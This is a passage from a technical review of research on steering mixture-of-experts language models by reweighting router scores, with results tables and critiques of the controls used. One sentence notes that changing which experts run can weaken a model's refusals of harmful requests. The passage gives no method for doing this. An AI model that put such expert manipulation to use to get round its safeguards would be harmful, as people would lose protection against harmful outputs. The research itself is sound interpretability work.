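The sum includes only the tokens t for which expert j runs. Before training, no expert is better suited than another to sentences about time or places. Suppose expert A receives sentences about time and expert B receives sentences about places. Swapping these assignments before training could produce an equally good model with the experts' roles reversed. But in either trained model, forcing the time expert to run on a sentence about places would push the prediction towards time words.

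The perplexity comparison is between models whose experts had adapted to their routes, whereas steering changes the route after the experts have learned their roles. Changing routes that late can raise perplexity far more. Random routing throughout training raised it by 3% in these small models. Chen and Yao's random routing raised it by 1,667% in a finished model, though that model was much larger and had a different design.

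A fixed random router still uses the hidden state, so it tends to send tokens with similar hidden states to the same experts, and the rest of the model can learn hidden states that suit it. A hash of position ignores the content, which may be why it did worse. It also makes an expert less likely to specialise in time words. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran their steering tests only on models with learned routers, so nobody knows whether an expert in time words would appear under a hash.

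Routing could still be important despite these small losses, because both arbitrary methods did worse than a dense layer of only 12 neurons. Learned routing of the same kind beat that dense layer by just 0.56 points, so switching to an arbitrary router lost more than the entire benefit of having many experts to choose from. Routing can make only a small difference in these models, and a full-size MoE model could lose much more from arbitrary routing.

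Ternovtsii and Bilak also checked whether the same roles appear when training starts from different random weights. They matched each expert in one model with the expert in the other whose 20 favoured words overlapped most with its own. The average Jaccard index was 0.15 for one design and 0.13 for another, or about five shared words out of 20. This is about five times chance, because each match was the best of 1,024 candidates, and the best of 1,024 random word lists would score about 0.03. Ternovtsii and Bilak report 500 times chance because they compared their best matches with the expected score for a single random pair, 0.0003. Roles recur only roughly, and an expert's label applies only to the trained model it came from.

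### "Driver" experts

Reweighting can also test whether an expert matters to a task without first giving the expert a semantic label. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (January 2026; not the Hu group that developed Counterfactual Routing) distinguished two kinds of influential expert: "domain" experts, which the router selects often and confidently on one kind of text, and "driver" experts, whose router scores have a large effect on the output. To find drivers, they changed the router scores by a fixed amount and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new predictions and the normal ones.

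They then multiplied the chosen experts' scores by a factor such as 1.2 to raise them or 0.8 to lower them. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent, averaged over Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE.

| | School mathematics | MMLU | Emotion in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Domain experts raised | 83.5 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Domain experts lowered | 79.9 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
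| Driver experts raised | 83.5 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Driver experts lowered | 75.4 | 56.2 | 48.3 |

Hu, Li and colleagues report average gains of 3.00% from raising driver experts and 2.08% from raising domain experts, but the gains across the nine accuracy results in their tables average 2.0 and 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the driver experts hurt performance much more than raising them helped, which suggests that these experts matter and that the router already gives them roughly the right weight.

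One row of the mathematics results for raised experts is probably a copying error. All three models have the same accuracy, to four decimal places, whether the domain or the driver experts were raised. If the two sets contained the same experts, lowering them should also have given identical results, but it didn't. Mixtral's starting score of 80% is also far above the 62% that Shi and colleagues measured on the same set of problems, so the two groups must have used different versions or test conditions.

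The experiment had no control with random experts, so any change to a few router scores might have had similar effects. Multiplying by 1.2 also lowers negative scores, for example from −1.0 to −1.2, whereas adding a fixed amount would raise every chosen expert's score. Even with both problems fixed, a rise in accuracy would show that an expert is useful but not what it does.

### Answering from the document instead of memory

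When a prompt includes a document, a model can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that affect this choice. They took questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They tested each question with and without its passage and compared how often each expert ran on the question's tokens.

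To steer a model towards the document, they raised experts that ran more often when the passage was present and lowered those that ran more often when it was absent. They set a raised expert's score just above the highest in its layer, and a lowered expert's score just below the lowest. A raised expert therefore runs without taking almost all of the gate weight, which reduces the risk that an effect is an artefact of gate size.

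They then measured how often the answers were faithful to the document, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document lacks the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Altered facts (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
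| Ordinary reading comprehension (MCTest) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

An answer that is faithful to a document can still be false. Given a document that attributes the iPod to Google, Qwen3 normally named Apple as the developer, but after steering it named Google.

These results are better evidence of an existing ability than a rise in the probability of a few words. The models already followed the document on many questions, and the steered experts run more often when a document is present. Fayyaz and colleagues identified these experts using accurate passages, then tested the steering on false, contradictory and incomplete ones. A general increase in caution could explain the gains in the first two rows, where the model should point out a contradiction or say that the question is unanswerable, but not the gains on altered facts, where it has to give a specific answer. However, the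 table compares steered models only with unsteered ones, so it doesn't show how much steering a random set of experts would have changed the scores.

Changing which experts run can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### A latent behaviour or a push on the output?

A behaviour is latent if a model can produce it on some inputs without intervention but doesn't on the current prompt. Raising an expert might bring out a latent behaviour, but it might also just make certain words more likely. An expert whose output favours those words will have this effect if given enough weight, even if the model never uses the expert that way without intervention.

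Held-out tests guard against choosing only the examples that work. In an early demonstration in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues used four hand-picked experts to steer a GPT-2 model towards themes such as climate change and police brutality. They acknowledge that many other experts didn't steer the text in any such recognisable way.

Athmaram and colleagues used a stricter test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran Chinese words about religion through the model and noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then added 8 to the router scores of those experts in layers 16 to 31 while the model continued 60 neutral English prompts. English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as when they gave the same bonus to one random expert per layer. On a second list of religion words, which they had not used to choose the experts, the ratio was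 12.4. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect can't come from repeating the words used to choose the experts.

However, the method failed for most of the nine topics. It had strong effects only for religion and money, and a weak effect for law. Raising the experts for nature made nature words less likely and religion words more likely, so experts that run on a topic don't necessarily promote words about it.

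Random experts are a fair comparison only if raising them pushes the model equally hard, so Athmaram and colleagues also tried random experts matched to the religion experts by usage frequency or output length. The religion experts made religion words 3.7 times as likely as the frequency-matched experts did and 6.6 times as likely as the length-matched experts did, so the choice of expert matters. But the bonus gave each chosen expert a gate weight of about 0.96, while the top expert normally gets about 0.42. When they set the weight to 0.42 before rescaling (0.55 after), religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but the result for the second word list was no longer reliable. When they set it to an equal share of one eighth, the effect disappeared.

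Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) also used random experts as a control in *Routes of Reasoning*. They changed the scores of experts associated with planning, reflection and other parts of a model's written reasoning, choosing the experts on development problems and testing them on new ones. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the output always got shorter, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Random sets of the same size made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases, so the shortening wasn't a general effect of disturbing the router. But the chosen sets were selected from many alternatives, and the random ones apparently weren't. A fairer control would use random sets selected through an equally extensive search.

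The change should also appear in fluent text. In experiments by Athmaram and colleagues, raising the money experts made money words 3.6 times as likely as a random path did, but these words still made up only about 1% of what the model wrote, no more than with the random path. Changing the format had a much larger effect. A colon often comes before a data type in Python code, but separates hours and minutes in a clock time. When the researchers forced a colon in code onto the experts used for clock times, the share of digits in the continuation rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. However, the model wrote strings such as "188108824081" rather than valid times.

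Stopping the steering early helps show what sustains a change in the output. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits already in the text make further digits more likely, while words about a topic don't reinforce themselves this way. A coherent answer that continued after the steering stopped would be good evidence of a latent behaviour, but a run of digits could just be the model continuing a pattern.

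Finally, the router should select the same experts on some natural inputs, and removing them there should weaken the behaviour. The temporal and geographic experts in Ternovtsii and Bilak's small models pass this test. Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert in one layer of Qwen3, on prompts where the router had selected it. Compared with removing a matched expert, this changed the probability of religion words by −0.09 percentage points (95% interval −0.43 to 0.24). They call the result inconclusive because other experts may have compensated, and they did not remove the whole path.

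If a search finds no natural input for which the router selects the expert without intervention, the behaviour seen when the expert is raised may occur only under the intervention, or the search may have missed a rare input that triggers it.
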